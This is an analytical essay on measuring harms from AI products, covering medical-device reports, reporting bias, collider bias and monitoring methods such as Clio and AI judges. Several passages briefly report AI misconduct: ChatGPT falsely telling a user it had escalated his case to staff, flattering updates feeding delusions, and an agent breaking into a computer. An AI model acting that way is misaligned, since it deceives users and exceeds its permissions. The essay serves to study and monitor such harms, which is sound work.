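The United States already has a reporting system like the one for drugs that covers some AI products. Manufacturers of medical devices must tell the FDA about deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions, and doctors and patients can report too. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) matches 823 AI devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Two products, a machine that identifies microbes and a blood-sugar monitor, account for 594 of those reports.

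This doesn't make them the two worst devices. Babic and colleagues point out that the devices' makers may be more diligent about reporting, and several reports about the blood-sugar monitor describe user mistakes, such as using an expired test strip. A system that monitors hospital patients' heart rates had only two reports, but both described a failure to send emergency alerts to the right people, which could easily kill someone.

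The reports also lack detail. None of the 943 includes the location of the event, and 73% omit whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 43% for devices in general. Two reports are labelled as deaths, but in both cases the text links the death to other causes or contains no sign that the device was involved.

Babic and colleagues' most important objection is that some AI faults can't appear in any single report. Suppose a program gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease, and 30 of them turn out to have it. The program greatly overestimated the risk, but it gave each of the 70 healthy patients a 20% chance of being healthy, so no individual result looks like a malfunction. Doctors may also stop using a program that doesn't help them, and nobody files a report about that.

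Reports can still be informative, as recalls show. For *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) searched the FDA's reports and safety notices from 18 European countries for 903 AI devices. Half of the 16 devices that appeared in both had been recalled, compared with 2.7% of the 826 that appeared in neither. European notices often announce repairs, so a notice may be part of the same response as the recall. But because so many devices had no reports, they still made up 22 of the 43 recalled. Having no reports was therefore poor evidence that a device was safe, although the search relied on names and may have missed some reports.

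Even a dramatic rise in reports can be hard to interpret, as with TruDi, a surgical navigation system. In about three years on the market before its maker added AI in 2021, TruDi drew seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. The FDA has since received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and other adverse events, according to a Reuters investigation published by Tuoi Tre News as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026). That is around nine times as many a year. Two patients who had strokes are suing and allege that the AI contributed. The company that now owns TruDi says the reports show only that surgeons were using the system when something went wrong.

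If surgeons used TruDi three times as often and were three times as likely to report problems, there would be nine times as many reports even if its safety had not changed. Nobody outside the company can rule this out without knowing how many operations used it. But the rise in reports is large enough, and the injuries serious enough, that the company should have to disclose that number.

### How far the comparison holds

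*Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* argues that people who monitor medical AI can learn a lot from drug safety, and that AI's opacity doesn't prevent this, because nobody fully understands how some widely used drugs work either. That seems right, but chatbots and agents differ from drugs in ways that affect what investigators can do with reports.

AI companies have better records of how their products are used than drug makers do. A drug maker can't watch a patient take a tablet, but a chatbot company may have the whole conversation and knows how many people use its product. It can therefore calculate rates directly, at least for harms visible in the logs, and needs disproportionality analysis less. Outside investigators are in a worse position than drug regulators. The FDA pools reports about every manufacturer's drugs, so it can compare the reports about one drug with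 those about all the others. Someone who has complaints about only one chatbot can't make that comparison, and so can't tell whether 20 reports of delusions out of 100 is unusual.

AI products change much faster than drugs. A tablet sold in 2025 contains the same molecule as one sold in 2015, so ten years of reports about it can accumulate. Among withdrawn drugs launched after 1960, the median time from launch to the first published report of the reaction that led to withdrawal was four years. OpenAI withdrew its flattering ChatGPT update within days. *From model failure to system harm* cites an analysis in which 44.9% of radiology AI devices had received software updates. A report that doesn't record the version may therefore describe a product that no longer exists, and few users know which version they have.

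Drug safety also has an agreed vocabulary. Analysts code "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" as the same reaction, so reports from different countries can be counted together. AI safety has no such agreement on when heavy chatbot use becomes dependence or when flattery becomes harmful.

Finally, a chatbot user usually has no clinician to examine them, rule out other causes and write the report, so the user has to do it all, perhaps while unwell. This means no busy doctor can forget to pass the case on, but it also removes the person best able to recognise the same problem in several patients. Even so, many clinicians who encounter harm don't report it. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey on materiovigilance* pooled surveys about medical devices of all kinds. About 45% of health professionals had come across a harmful event involving a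 device, and about 17% had ever reported one.

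## How do uneven reports lead to wrong conclusions?

Even if every report is true, uneven reporting can lead an incident review to the wrong conclusion about which group suffers most, which harm is worst, whether things are improving or what caused the harm.

### Which group suffers most

In an invented example, a chatbot has two groups of users:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
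| Harms | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Reporting rate | 10% | 1% |
| Reports | 100 | 40 |

B's members face four times the risk of A's, but A's members report ten times as large a share of their harms. An investigator who knows only the numbers of users and reports will therefore conclude that A's members face 2.5 times the risk of B's. If B's members reported 2.5% of their harms, the groups would tie at 100 reports each.

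The American surveys found a gap this large between victims of debt-relief fraud and buyers of fraudulent weight-loss products. Gaps between groups of people can be smaller. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of police crash reports, cites research from Hong Kong in which police records included between 57.5% and 59.9% of crashes that required hospital care, but only about a third of those that injured children and cyclists. That gap is less than twofold, so it would reverse a ranking only if the true rates were fairly close.

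Acting on a wrong ranking can make it look more convincing. Suppose the company responds by monitoring group A more closely, and A's reporting rate doubles. The next count is 200 reports against 40. *Dynamic Amplification of Risk-Estimate Bias Through Differential Detection* (Sharvit and Mandel, 2026) models a similar loop in medicine, where men whose relatives have had prostate cancer may get more tests, which find more cancers. It shows that if two groups have the same true risk, the observed risk ratio equals the ratio of their detection rates. If a company catches 80% of harms in previously flagged accounts and 20% in all others, the flagged accounts will look four times as risky even when the true risk is the same, however many years of data the company collects.

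Dai and colleagues look for harm by comparing each group's share of reports with its share of users. Group A sends 71.4% of the reports but makes up 50% of the users, so it is overrepresented by a factor of 1.43.

To get from reports to harm, they define a group's report-to-incidence ratio as its number of reports divided by its number of harms. This ratio is 10% for A, 1% for B and 2.8% for all users together (140 ÷ 5,000). It includes false reports, so in principle it can exceed 100%. Their Proposition 3.2 concerns relative risk, which is a group's harm rate divided by the average harm rate:

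If a group is overrepresented by a factor of at least β, and its report-to-incidence ratio is at most b times the average, then its relative risk is at least β/b.

The three-step proof uses P(report) and P(harm) for the rates of reporting and harm among all users, and P(report | G) and P(harm | G) for the same rates in group G.

1. The assumption about b means that P(report | G) ÷ P(harm | G) ≤ b × P(report) ÷ P(harm).
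2. Rearranging gives P(harm | G) ÷ P(harm) ≥ (1/b) × P(report | G) ÷ P(report). The left side is the relative risk.
3. By Bayes' rule, P(report | G) ÷ P(report) equals the group's share of reports divided by its share of users, which is at least β. The relative risk is therefore at least β/b.

Their example assumes that b is 1.25, which gives a relative risk of at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25 = 1.4. An investigator who made the same assumption about group A would calculate a relative risk of at least 1.43 ÷ 1.25 = 1.14 and conclude that A is harmed more often than average. But A's true b is 10% ÷ 2.8% = 3.57, which gives 1.43 ÷ 3.57 = 0.4. This matches A's actual relative risk, since its harm rate is 0.1% and the average is 0.25%. The proposition holds in both cases, but the conclusion depends on b, which investigators can't determine from the reports.

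The method may never flag a group that reports little. B makes up half the users but sends only 28.6% of the reports, so it is underrepresented, and more reports in the same proportions would only confirm this. For B to be overrepresented by a factor of even 1.2, it would have to send 150 reports for every 100 from A, instead of the current 40. If two groups are overrepresented by the same factor, the method also tends to find the larger one first.

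### The method on vaccine and mortgage data

The method rechecks the figures after every report, so it has to avoid raising an alarm over a chance run of reports from one group. One version uses an imaginary gambler for each group, who starts with $1 and bets that the next report will come from that group. The odds are set so that they would be fair if the group were overrepresented by exactly β.

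Suppose a group makes up 10% of users and β is 2. The gambler might multiply the money by 1.4 when a report comes from the group and by 0.9 when it doesn't. If the group sends 20% of reports, the bet is fair (0.2 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1). If it sends 40%, a $1 stake typically grows by about 7% per report and reaches $290 after about 80 reports. A gambler without an advantage has at most a 1 in 290 chance of ever turning $1 into $290. With 29 groups, the chance of any false alarm is therefore at most 10%.

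Dai and colleagues applied this test to American reports of myocarditis after COVID-19 vaccination, taken in order of arrival and divided into 29 groups by age and sex. With β set at 2, it flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241, on 8 May, both before the FDA's warning in June. But the researchers already knew which reaction to look for. They suggest that published case studies could have pointed an investigator to myocarditis in early 2021. That is plausible, but it means the test depended on somebody first noticing a few odd cases.

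For mortgages there were no reports, so they simulated them from applications made in 2019 to three of the largest American lenders. The harm was the refusal of a loan to somebody whose debts were low relative to income. They divided applicants into 115 groups by race, sex and age, and tried three patterns of reporting:

| Who reports | Reports before the first alarm | True relative risk of the group flagged |
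|---|---|---|
| Mostly refused applicants with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 |
| Everyone who was refused | 519 | 1.65 |
| Mostly refused applicants with poor finances | 403 | 1.65 |

These are averages for the betting test with β at 1.2. It found groups that had actually suffered more, even when most reports came from people whom the lender had some reason to refuse. Another version of the test was quicker but less reliable. With β at 1.6 and the last pattern of reporting, the first group it flagged had an average relative risk of only 1.05. This is consistent with the proposition, because one group's report-to-incidence ratio under that pattern was 2.7 times the average, so β = 1.6 guaranteed only that the relative risk was at least about 0.6.

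In the simulation, two refused applicants with equally healthy finances were equally likely to report, whatever their race, sex or age. The simulation therefore didn't test cases like group B, whose members keep quiet for reasons unrelated to the strength of their complaint.

### Which harm is worst

Reports can also mislead investigators about how severe a harm usually is. In this invented example, a chatbot harms 10,000 people through wrong medical advice and another 10,000 through emotional dependence:

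| | Wrong medical advice | Emotional dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Severe cases | 100 | 500 |
| Mild cases | 9,900 | 9,500 |
| Reporting rate, severe cases | 20% | 1% |
| Reporting rate, mild cases | 0.1% | 1% |
| Reports of severe cases | 20 | 5 |
| Reports of mild cases | about 10 | 95 |

Two-thirds of the reports about medical advice describe a severe case, compared with 5% of those about dependence. An investigator would probably conclude that wrong medical advice is much more dangerous than dependence, even though dependence is actually five times as likely to be severe.

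The reporting rates in the example are invented, but the pattern is plausible. A badly wrong dose may put someone in hospital, where a doctor asks what happened, while a slightly wrong dose may go unnoticed. By contrast, severe dependence may be no more likely than mild dependence to cause a noticeable event.

A review could avoid part of the error by comparing severe cases only with other severe cases, but here the counts would still be 20 and 5. The investigator needs a reporting rate for each harm at each level of severity.

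### Whether things are improving

Trends are more robust than rankings, because a reporting rate that stays constant cancels out when you compare one year with the next. If harms rise from 1,000 to 1,500 and people report 2% of them in both years, reports rise from 20 to 30, and the investigator correctly sees a 50% increase. But if the reporting rate falls to 1% in the second year, the investigator gets only 15 reports, and harms appear to have fallen by 25%.

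Mengesha and colleagues rely on this when they compare one year with the next. They argue that stable biases cancel out as long as analysts measure in the same way each time. But the overall reporting rate can change even if no group changes its behaviour. Suppose that a year later group A has shrunk to 500,000 users and group B has grown to two million, with the same harm rates and reporting rates as before:

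| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 2,000,000 | 2,500,000 |
| Harms | 5,000 | 8,500 |
| Reports | 140 | 130 |

Harms rise by 70% while reports fall by 7%, because a larger share of users now belongs to the group that rarely reports them. This could easily happen to a company that expands from the United States into countries where few people know how to complain to it.

A single organisation can also create a false trend. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the American tipline for child sexual abuse material. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* puts the number of reports connected with generative AI at 4,700 in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Amazon sent 1.1 million of the 2025 reports, and they contained nothing that investigators could act on.

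The New York Times treated the total of 485,000 reports for the first half of 2025 as evidence of a flood of AI-made abuse images. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* reports that 380,000 of them came from Amazon and that none of those concerned AI-generated material. Amazon had been scanning its AI training data for copies of known images, using a deliberately loose threshold that produced many false matches. The tipline's form had one "Generative AI" box, which companies ticked for different reasons. The misunderstanding lasted six months, until Bloomberg looked into Amazon's figures, and by then it had appeared in the press release for a Senate bill.

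Pfefferkorn concluded that there had never been a massive increase in AI-generated material, but the reports don't establish that either. In reports received between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC staff identified more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while the companies that sent them had labelled just over 11,000. The companies' labelling therefore hid much of the problem, even though it exaggerated it in another respect.

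Dividing incidents by use doesn't correct for changes in the share of incidents reported. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* combined several sources into an index of AI incidents and an index of AI use. Between 2023 and 2025, incidents nearly quadrupled but use grew 19-fold, so the ratio fell by just over 80%. The paper interprets this as a sign that AI is becoming more reliable per use, but says that a growing share of incidents probably goes unreported. If the share reported had fallen by the same proportion as the ratio, the true rate would not have changed.

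The study checked its result by leaving out one source at a time, and the ratio still fell by between 69% and 89%. This guards against one odd source, but not against a decline in reporting across several. Better detection by the companies, by contrast, would make the fall look too small. The figures firmly support the claim that use grew faster than recorded incidents, but it is much less certain whether AI became safer per use.

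A change in reporting rules can break a trend on a known date. NHTSA changed its rules for reporting crashes of automated vehicles on 16 June 2025. According to the Federal Register notice, the new rules set a property-damage threshold for less severe crashes of self-driving vehicles and mostly ended duplicate reports of the same crash. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* objects that makers of cars that only assist the driver no longer have to report a crash just because the car needed towing.

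Some self-driving vehicle crashes that would have counted in 2024 therefore didn't count in the second half of 2025. This could explain part of the fall from 9.4 to 5.4 crashes per million miles, as calculated from Mengesha and colleagues' figures. An analyst could check by applying the newer rules to the older crashes, if the old reports contain enough detail.

### What caused the harm

Reports describe people who came to harm, so on their own they can't show how those people differed from everyone else. Suppose 400 users of a chatbot have a severe mental health crisis, and 290 of them (72.5%) had switched on a feature that remembers earlier conversations. That would be suspicious if only half of all users had the feature on, but it is what we would expect by chance if 72.5% of all users did.

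Selection can also create links between unrelated things. *Collider scope* (Munafò, Tilling and colleagues, 2017) points out that an unrepresentative sample can distort the relationships between things as well as estimates of how common they are, though researchers often expect it to distort only the estimates. *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* (Griffith, Morris and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a prestigious school that selects children for academic or sporting ability. Even if the two abilities are unrelated among children in general, a pupil who is bad at sport must have got in for academic ability, so at the school the sporty pupils will seem less academic. Statisticians call this collider bias because two causes "collide" in deciding who gets into the sample.

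An incident review that covers only severe cases works like the school. Here are the same 400 crises, on the assumption that the chatbot has 10,000 users of each of four kinds:

| | Memory off | Memory on |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier mental illness | 10 crises | 100 crises |
| Earlier mental illness | 100 crises | 190 crises |

The memory feature causes 90 extra crises per 10,000 users, whether or not they have been ill before. But an investigator who sees only the crises will find that the feature was on in 91% of cases without an earlier illness and in 66% of cases with one. The second figure is lower because earlier illness can lead to a crisis even when the feature is off. An investigator who overlooks this could easily conclude, wrongly, that the feature does less harm to people who have been ill, or that they tend to switch it off.

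Griffith and colleagues note that the false link disappears if the effects of the two causes multiply exactly. In the table, there would then be 1,000 crises among people with both an earlier illness and the feature, and the feature would be on in 91% of cases in both rows. But the investigator can't tell from the severe cases alone how the causes combine.

A similar error occurs when mild cases are more likely to be recorded in one group than in another. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, health workers could often get tested with mild symptoms, while other people mostly had to be ill enough for hospital. Health workers therefore had milder disease than other people in the test data, and *Causal inference methods for systematic reviews* describes how early studies made their job appear to protect them against severe COVID-19. Programmers could appear safer than other AI users for the same reason.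 Suppose that 10% of harms are severe in both groups. Programmers report 20% of their harms, whether mild or severe, while other users report 20% of severe harms but only 1% of mild ones. Only 10% of the programmers' reports would then describe severe harm, compared with 69% of other users' reports. A company might credit the coding tool's safeguards for this difference, when it comes entirely from programmers reporting a larger share of mild harms.

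A study of blood-pressure drugs shows how unstable such results can be. Among users of a British symptom-tracking app, people who took ACE inhibitors were twice as likely to report symptoms that suggested COVID-19. In an earlier, smaller set of data from the same app, the odds ratio was above four. Among users who had been tested for COVID-19, the drugs appeared mildly protective. Griffith and colleagues think the simplest explanation is that each group had been selected differently.

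AI companies could create the same problem by saving full logs only for severe incidents. *Conceptual causal framework to assess the effect of SARS-CoV-2 variants* warns that when hospitals identify the virus variant mainly in their sickest patients, comparisons of variants start from a sample chosen for severity. A company that saved logs this way would have the same difficulty working out which version of its model is more dangerous.

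### How far unreported cases could change the answer

An investigator who doesn't know what the missing cases are like can still work out the most they could change. Suppose 60% of reported incidents are severe. If none of the unreported incidents are severe, the true share is as low as it can be, and if all of them are, it is as high as it can be:

lowest possible share = reported share × (1 − share missing)

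highest possible share = lowest possible share + share missing

| Incidents that go unreported | Possible share of all incidents that are severe |
|---|---|
| 10% | 54% to 64% |
| 50% | 30% to 80% |
| 90% | 6% to 96% |
| 99% | 0.6% to 99.6% |

The range is always as wide as the missing share. The economist Charles Manski developed bounds of this kind. In *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, Srivastava and Sah (2026) recommend them for AI incident databases because these databases favour highly visible events.

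When 90% of incidents go unreported, the range is nearly useless without a further assumption. If unreported incidents are no more likely to be severe than reported ones, the upper limit drops from 96% to 60%. That assumption is reasonable for billing errors but doubtful for suicides or delusions, because the harm itself can stop people from reporting.

Rough limits on reporting rates can be enough to correct a ranking. In the example of the two groups, suppose a survey suggests that group A reports 5% to 20% of its harms and group B reports 0.5% to 2%. A's 100 reports then represent 500 to 2,000 harms, and B's 40 represent 2,000 to 8,000. Although each estimate is uncertain by a factor of four, B has suffered at least as many harms as A. If B's reporting rate could be as high as 4%, the ranges would overlap and the investigator could not rank the groups.

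Srivastava and Sah also suggest the E-value, which measures how strong a hidden common cause would have to be to explain away a risk ratio (RR):

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

In the reports, group A looks 2.5 times as risky as group B, but the two groups could have the same risk if A's members were only 2.5 times as likely to report harm. The E-value for this difference is 4.4, meaning that a hidden factor would need to raise both the chance of belonging to group A and the chance of harm at least 4.4-fold to explain it. The E-value helps assess hidden common causes, but it doesn't account for uneven reporting, so it would give an investigator too much confidence in a comparison of report counts.

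### What a single report can prove

One verified report is enough to prove that a failure can happen, even if the reports as a whole aren't representative. Allan Brooks's transcript, together with OpenAI's confirmation, proves that ChatGPT could falsely claim to have escalated a conversation to the company's staff. This holds even though Brooks was unusually persistent and his case reached the newspapers. But the transcript can't show whether this happens to one distressed user in ten or one in 100,000.

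A single report can also disprove a claim that something never happens. If a company says its agent cannot send an email without the user's permission, one verified case of the agent doing so is enough to disprove the claim, but a lack of reports can't prove it true.

Verification matters more when there is one report than when there are a hundred, because if the only report is false, no evidence is left. The investigator has to check that the transcript is complete and record which version of the model produced it. Seeing the failure again when staff repeat the conversation is strong confirmation. If it doesn't recur, the report may still be true, because models can answer the same question differently each time.

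Verified reports also give a minimum number of people harmed. If the reports are true and describe different people, at least 100 people in group A and 40 in group B came to harm, whatever the reporting rates. Mengesha and colleagues use incident databases this way, to set a minimum for an estimate of total harm. In their study of chatbots and self-harm, the minimum was so far below the estimate that it made little difference.

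Some decisions require only proof that a failure can happen, while others also require knowing how often it happens. A company whose agent has broken into a stranger's computer should stop the test without waiting to learn how often this occurs. Similarly, a company whose chatbot has given a wrong dose even once must look into the problem. But to decide whether to withdraw the chatbot from pharmacies, the company needs to know whether the error occurs once in 100 answers or once in ten million, and how often pharmacists make the same mistake.

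## How can investigators count harms that nobody reported?

Complaints can't tell a company how often its pharmacy chatbot gives a wrong dose. To find out, it needs active monitoring, which can take several forms:

| Method | What it finds | What it misses | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of conversations | How common a visible problem is | Rare failures, and anything that happens after the chat | The company, or evaluators it lets in |
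| Automated search of all conversations | Rare cases that fit a description | Cases that don't fit it | The company, or evaluators it lets in |
| Clustering of similar conversations | Patterns nobody was looking for | Single cases and small groups | The company |
| Population survey | Harm outside the chat, including harm to non-users | Harm that people don't recognise or can't recount | Anyone who can pay for it |
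| Test accounts | Failures, before they hurt anyone | How often real users meet them | Almost anyone |
| Comparison of two lists | An estimate of the cases on neither list | Cases that neither method could have caught | Whoever can match individual cases, usually the company |

### Samples of conversations

A random sample of conversations is as likely to include one from a contented or frightened user as one from anyone else. Larger samples can measure rarer failures. If a company samples 100,000 of its 100 million weekly conversations, a failure that occurs once in 1,000 conversations will appear about 100 times, but one that occurs once in a million has only a 10% chance of appearing. If a failure doesn't appear in the sample, it could still occur in as many as about 3 in 100,000 conversations (the 95% upper limit), or 3,000 a week.

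Someone then has to judge the sampled conversations, usually with software, and small errors matter a great deal when the problem is rare. Suppose 700 of every million users really show signs of psychosis. A detector catches 80% of them, or 560, and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of everybody else, or about 1,000. It flags more than twice the true number, and nearly two-thirds of the people it flags are false alarms. A company that knows the detector's error rates can correct for this:

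true share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (share of real cases caught − false-alarm rate)

Here that gives (0.156% − 0.1%) ÷ (80% − 0.1%) = 0.07%, which is right. But if the company believed the false-alarm rate was 0.12%, its estimate would be 0.045%, about a third too low.

The best-known estimates of this kind are in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The newsletter Platformer converted the percentages into people, using ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users:

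| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% (explicit signs) | 1.2 million | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The groups overlap, so the rows can't be added. OpenAI calls the figures initial estimates that may change materially. Its post gives neither the sample size nor the detector's error rates, so outsiders can't calculate a margin of error.

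Dividing the 560,000 by the nearly 50 crises that the New York Times found doesn't show what share of cases its reporters uncovered, because the two figures count different things. The Times counted crises that its reporters uncovered over months, while OpenAI counted users who showed possible signs of illness in a single week. Some of those users were probably ill before they used ChatGPT, some were false alarms, and the chatbot may have helped others. The dates differ too. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI analysed its sample after releasing GPT-5 in August, whereas the Times describes people who got into trouble with the earlier model in the spring and summer.

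A weekly figure doesn't convert into a yearly one either. The yearly total could be anywhere from 560,000, if the same people showed signs every week, to about 29 million, if they were different people each week.

Some mental health professionals told the Times that OpenAI may be understating the risk, because studies suggest that 5% to 15% of the population could be prone to delusional thinking. That range describes how many people might be vulnerable, so it doesn't contradict the estimate that 0.07% of users showed signs in one week. But it suggests that a flattering chatbot could harm far more people than that.

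Investigators would learn more from regular measurements than from a single estimate. If the share of users with signs of psychosis jumped from 0.07% to 0.1% in the week after an update, they would have good reason to suspect the update, since users' underlying health probably wouldn't change so quickly. OpenAI warns that future measurements may not be comparable with past ones because its tools will change. It could solve this by keeping the old sample and running each new detector on it, though it would have to store sensitive chats for longer.

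Later figures don't supply such a series. When OpenAI reported on GPT-5.5 Instant, it found that replies were safe more often in cases of suicide and self-harm, but it didn't measure how many users were in distress. According to Mengesha and colleagues, Google had published no comparable share for Gemini, the second-largest chatbot, by May 2026.

### Automated searches

Software can also search every conversation and find the one-in-a-million case that a sample would probably miss. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for break-ins this way. But a search misses harms that are not on its list. OpenAI's search missed psychological distress in early 2025 for this reason.

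Giving AI judges a broader instruction helps investigators find unreported harms. OpenAI has had AI judges review millions of conversations in several languages for replies that affected the user badly, explain what went wrong and quote the evidence. The judges found problems that users had described outright, some that showed only in a subtle change of tone, and some that users apparently could not perceive and so would never have reported. Still, a judge may miss the same problems as the model it is judging, particularly if the same company trained both, and a user who is delighted with a delusion shows no change of tone for the judge to detect.

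A search gives a minimum count of harmful conversations. Staff can estimate how many it missed by reading a random sample of the conversations it did not flag. Suppose software flags 10,000 of ten million conversations, and 6,000 of those turn out to be harmful. Staff then read 2,000 of the unflagged conversations and find one that is harmful. At that rate, the software missed about 5,000 more, which would nearly double the total. But one case is weak evidence, and the number missed could plausibly be from about 130 to 28,000. Staff would have to read many more conversations to narrow that range, and almost all of them would be harmless.

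### Clustering with Clio

Anthropic built a system called Clio to find patterns that nobody had thought to search for. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. A model summarises each conversation, for example by topic, and leaves out private details.
2. Software turns each summary into a list of numbers, so that similar summaries get similar numbers, and groups the closest ones together.
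3. A model gives each group a title and a description.
4. Clio arranges the groups, of which there may be thousands, into a hierarchy that analysts can browse.

Running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. In a test on 19,476 artificial chats with known topics, Clio reconstructed the categories with 94% accuracy.

Clio grouped together requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords about a single topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules on its own, but together they exposed a network of automated accounts producing spam. Clio also revealed that Anthropic's existing filters often missed translations of sexually explicit material and flagged only 31% of the conversations in a group of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. An investigator who had relied on those filters would have undercounted both.

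Clio is much less useful for rare harms, as Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge, because it looks for patterns across many conversations. Its results also depend on which feature analysts use to group the conversations. If they grouped by topic, a month of chats like Allan Brooks's might end up under mathematical research. They could ask the model to record whether the user seemed to be losing touch with reality, but then they would be searching for a problem they already knew about. Dai and colleagues add that, judging by what is public, Clio works on fixed batches of chats, so it is unclear whether it can follow a problem as it develops.

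To avoid identifying anyone, Clio drops groups with too few accounts or conversations, so it hides people in small groups more than others. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how to extract private information from Clio's output, gives the example of dropping groups with fewer than 50 chats. If 40 Telugu speakers received the same dangerous advice in one chat each, that rule would delete their group but keep a group of 4,000 English speakers with the same problem.

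Anthropic does not apply this rule in safety investigations, where a small number of authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. Outsiders see only the large groups. The published results also exclude business customers, so they would not cover a chatbot that an insurer built on Claude.

### Surveys and test accounts

Surveys can reach people whom no log would identify as harmed, such as victims of deepfakes, and researchers can run them without a company's permission. But the surveys that Mengesha and colleagues collected mostly measure use. In December 2025, 32% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for health information, twice the share a year earlier. In another survey, 12% of American teenagers said they used AI companions for emotional support. These figures help investigators estimate how many people are exposed to possible harm, but not how many were harmed.

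Rare harms are hard to count by asking people directly. Suppose a chatbot has seriously harmed one adult in 1,000, and one in 100 of the rest mistakenly reports such harm. A survey of 10,000 adults would get about ten true reports and 100 false ones. Interviewers would have to follow up each reported harm, and the survey would still miss people who have died or remain deluded.

Surveys are more informative when researchers can link answers to what people did. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and ran a month-long study of 981 people recruited to use it daily. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused the problems, since lonely people may turn to a chatbot more often, but complaints would hardly have revealed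 the link.

Researchers can use test accounts to pose as users and record what happens. Common Sense Media, an American group that reviews technology for families, tested OpenAI's version of ChatGPT for teenagers and found that it failed in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that some of the promised guardrails did not work. Test accounts are especially good at finding safeguards that fail without any visible sign, such as a parental alert that never arrives.

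But testers choose what to type. If a chatbot fails on 30% of their prompts, it may still fail in only one of every 10,000 real conversations, because few users write anything similar. The same applies to a company's own tests. OpenAI built its mental health evaluations around cases that its models were still getting wrong, and warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic.

### An estimate of harmful conversations about suicide

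Mengesha and colleagues combined several of these sources to estimate how often chatbots fail American users who seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They first searched the AI Incident Database, which had two matches for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Only six of the 12 were individual cases. Three were safety tests, and three were general accounts. One of these accounts, counted as an incident, was OpenAI's own published estimate of how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts.

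They then built an estimate that did not depend on anyone reporting harm:

1. They estimated the weekly American users of all chatbots from the number of ChatGPT users, the share of those in the United States (about 18%) and ChatGPT's share of web traffic. The result rose from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.
2. They assumed that 0.15% of these users had a relevant conversation each week, as in OpenAI's post.
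3. They assumed that 60% of those conversations went badly until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October, based on OpenAI's tests of successive models.

For December 2025, this gives about 365,000 relevant conversations a week, or 1.6 million in the month, of which about 130,000 went badly. Adding up each year gives the familiar totals of 2.4 million harmful conversations out of 4 million in 2024 and 4 million out of 12 million in 2025, so the estimated harm rate fell from 0.60 to 0.33.

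The yearly totals don't show how sharply harmful conversations fell in late 2025. By the same method, they peaked at roughly 600,000 in July 2025, then fell to 130,000 in December, about the same as in January 2024, when chatbots had a seventh as many American users. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and reversal within one period.

The estimate rests on these assumptions:

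| Assumption | How it could mislead |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT's figures apply to all chatbots | ChatGPT's share of users fell from about 80% to 60%, so any error grows over time; companion apps popular with teenagers may be worse |
| The 0.15%, published in October 2025, held throughout both years | If people confided less in chatbots in 2024, exposure grew by more than threefold |
| Americans resemble ChatGPT users worldwide | The totals could be too high or too low |
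| Each of these users has one relevant conversation a week | People who have several make the totals too low; a conversation that lasts several weeks counts more than once |
| Everyone used the default model | If many people stayed with an older model, the improvement is too large |
| Ordinary conversations go wrong as often as OpenAI's hard tests | The totals are probably much too high |

The most important assumption is that ChatGPT's figures apply to every chatbot, since Google and the companion apps had no comparable data. The most doubtful, given OpenAI's warning, is that ordinary conversations went wrong as often as those in the hard tests. If they went wrong a tenth as often, there would have been 240,000 harmful conversations in 2024 and 400,000 in 2025. The trend would be the same if the tests overstated the rate equally in both years.

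A fall from 60% to 8% is a reduction of 87%, but the reduction in harm may have been smaller. Clinicians who compared the October model's replies with GPT-4o's, also in difficult conversations, found only 52% fewer undesired ones. Applying the clinicians' figure from August onwards gives roughly 5 million harmful conversations in 2025 and a harm rate of about 0.42. The rate still falls, but by much less than with the 87% figure.

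Mengesha and colleagues simulated the possible results, allowing for errors of up to about a factor of two in the harm estimates and 1.5 in the exposure estimates. They gave a weight of 58.6% to "mitigating", where use is growing while harm per conversation falls, and 9.8% to "escalating", where both grow. The remaining 31.6% is unclassifiable. Since the error factors are themselves rough guesses, the 58.6% shows little more than that "mitigating" is probably the right label.

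### Comparing two lists

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and counting the marked fish in a second catch. Investigators can use this method, called capture-recapture, on two lists of harms.

Suppose users report 200 harms, a search of the logs finds 500, and 20 are on both lists. The search found 20 of the 200 reported harms, or 10%. If it also found 10% of all the others, its 500 cases are a tenth of the total:

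estimated total = (200 × 500) ÷ 20 = 5,000

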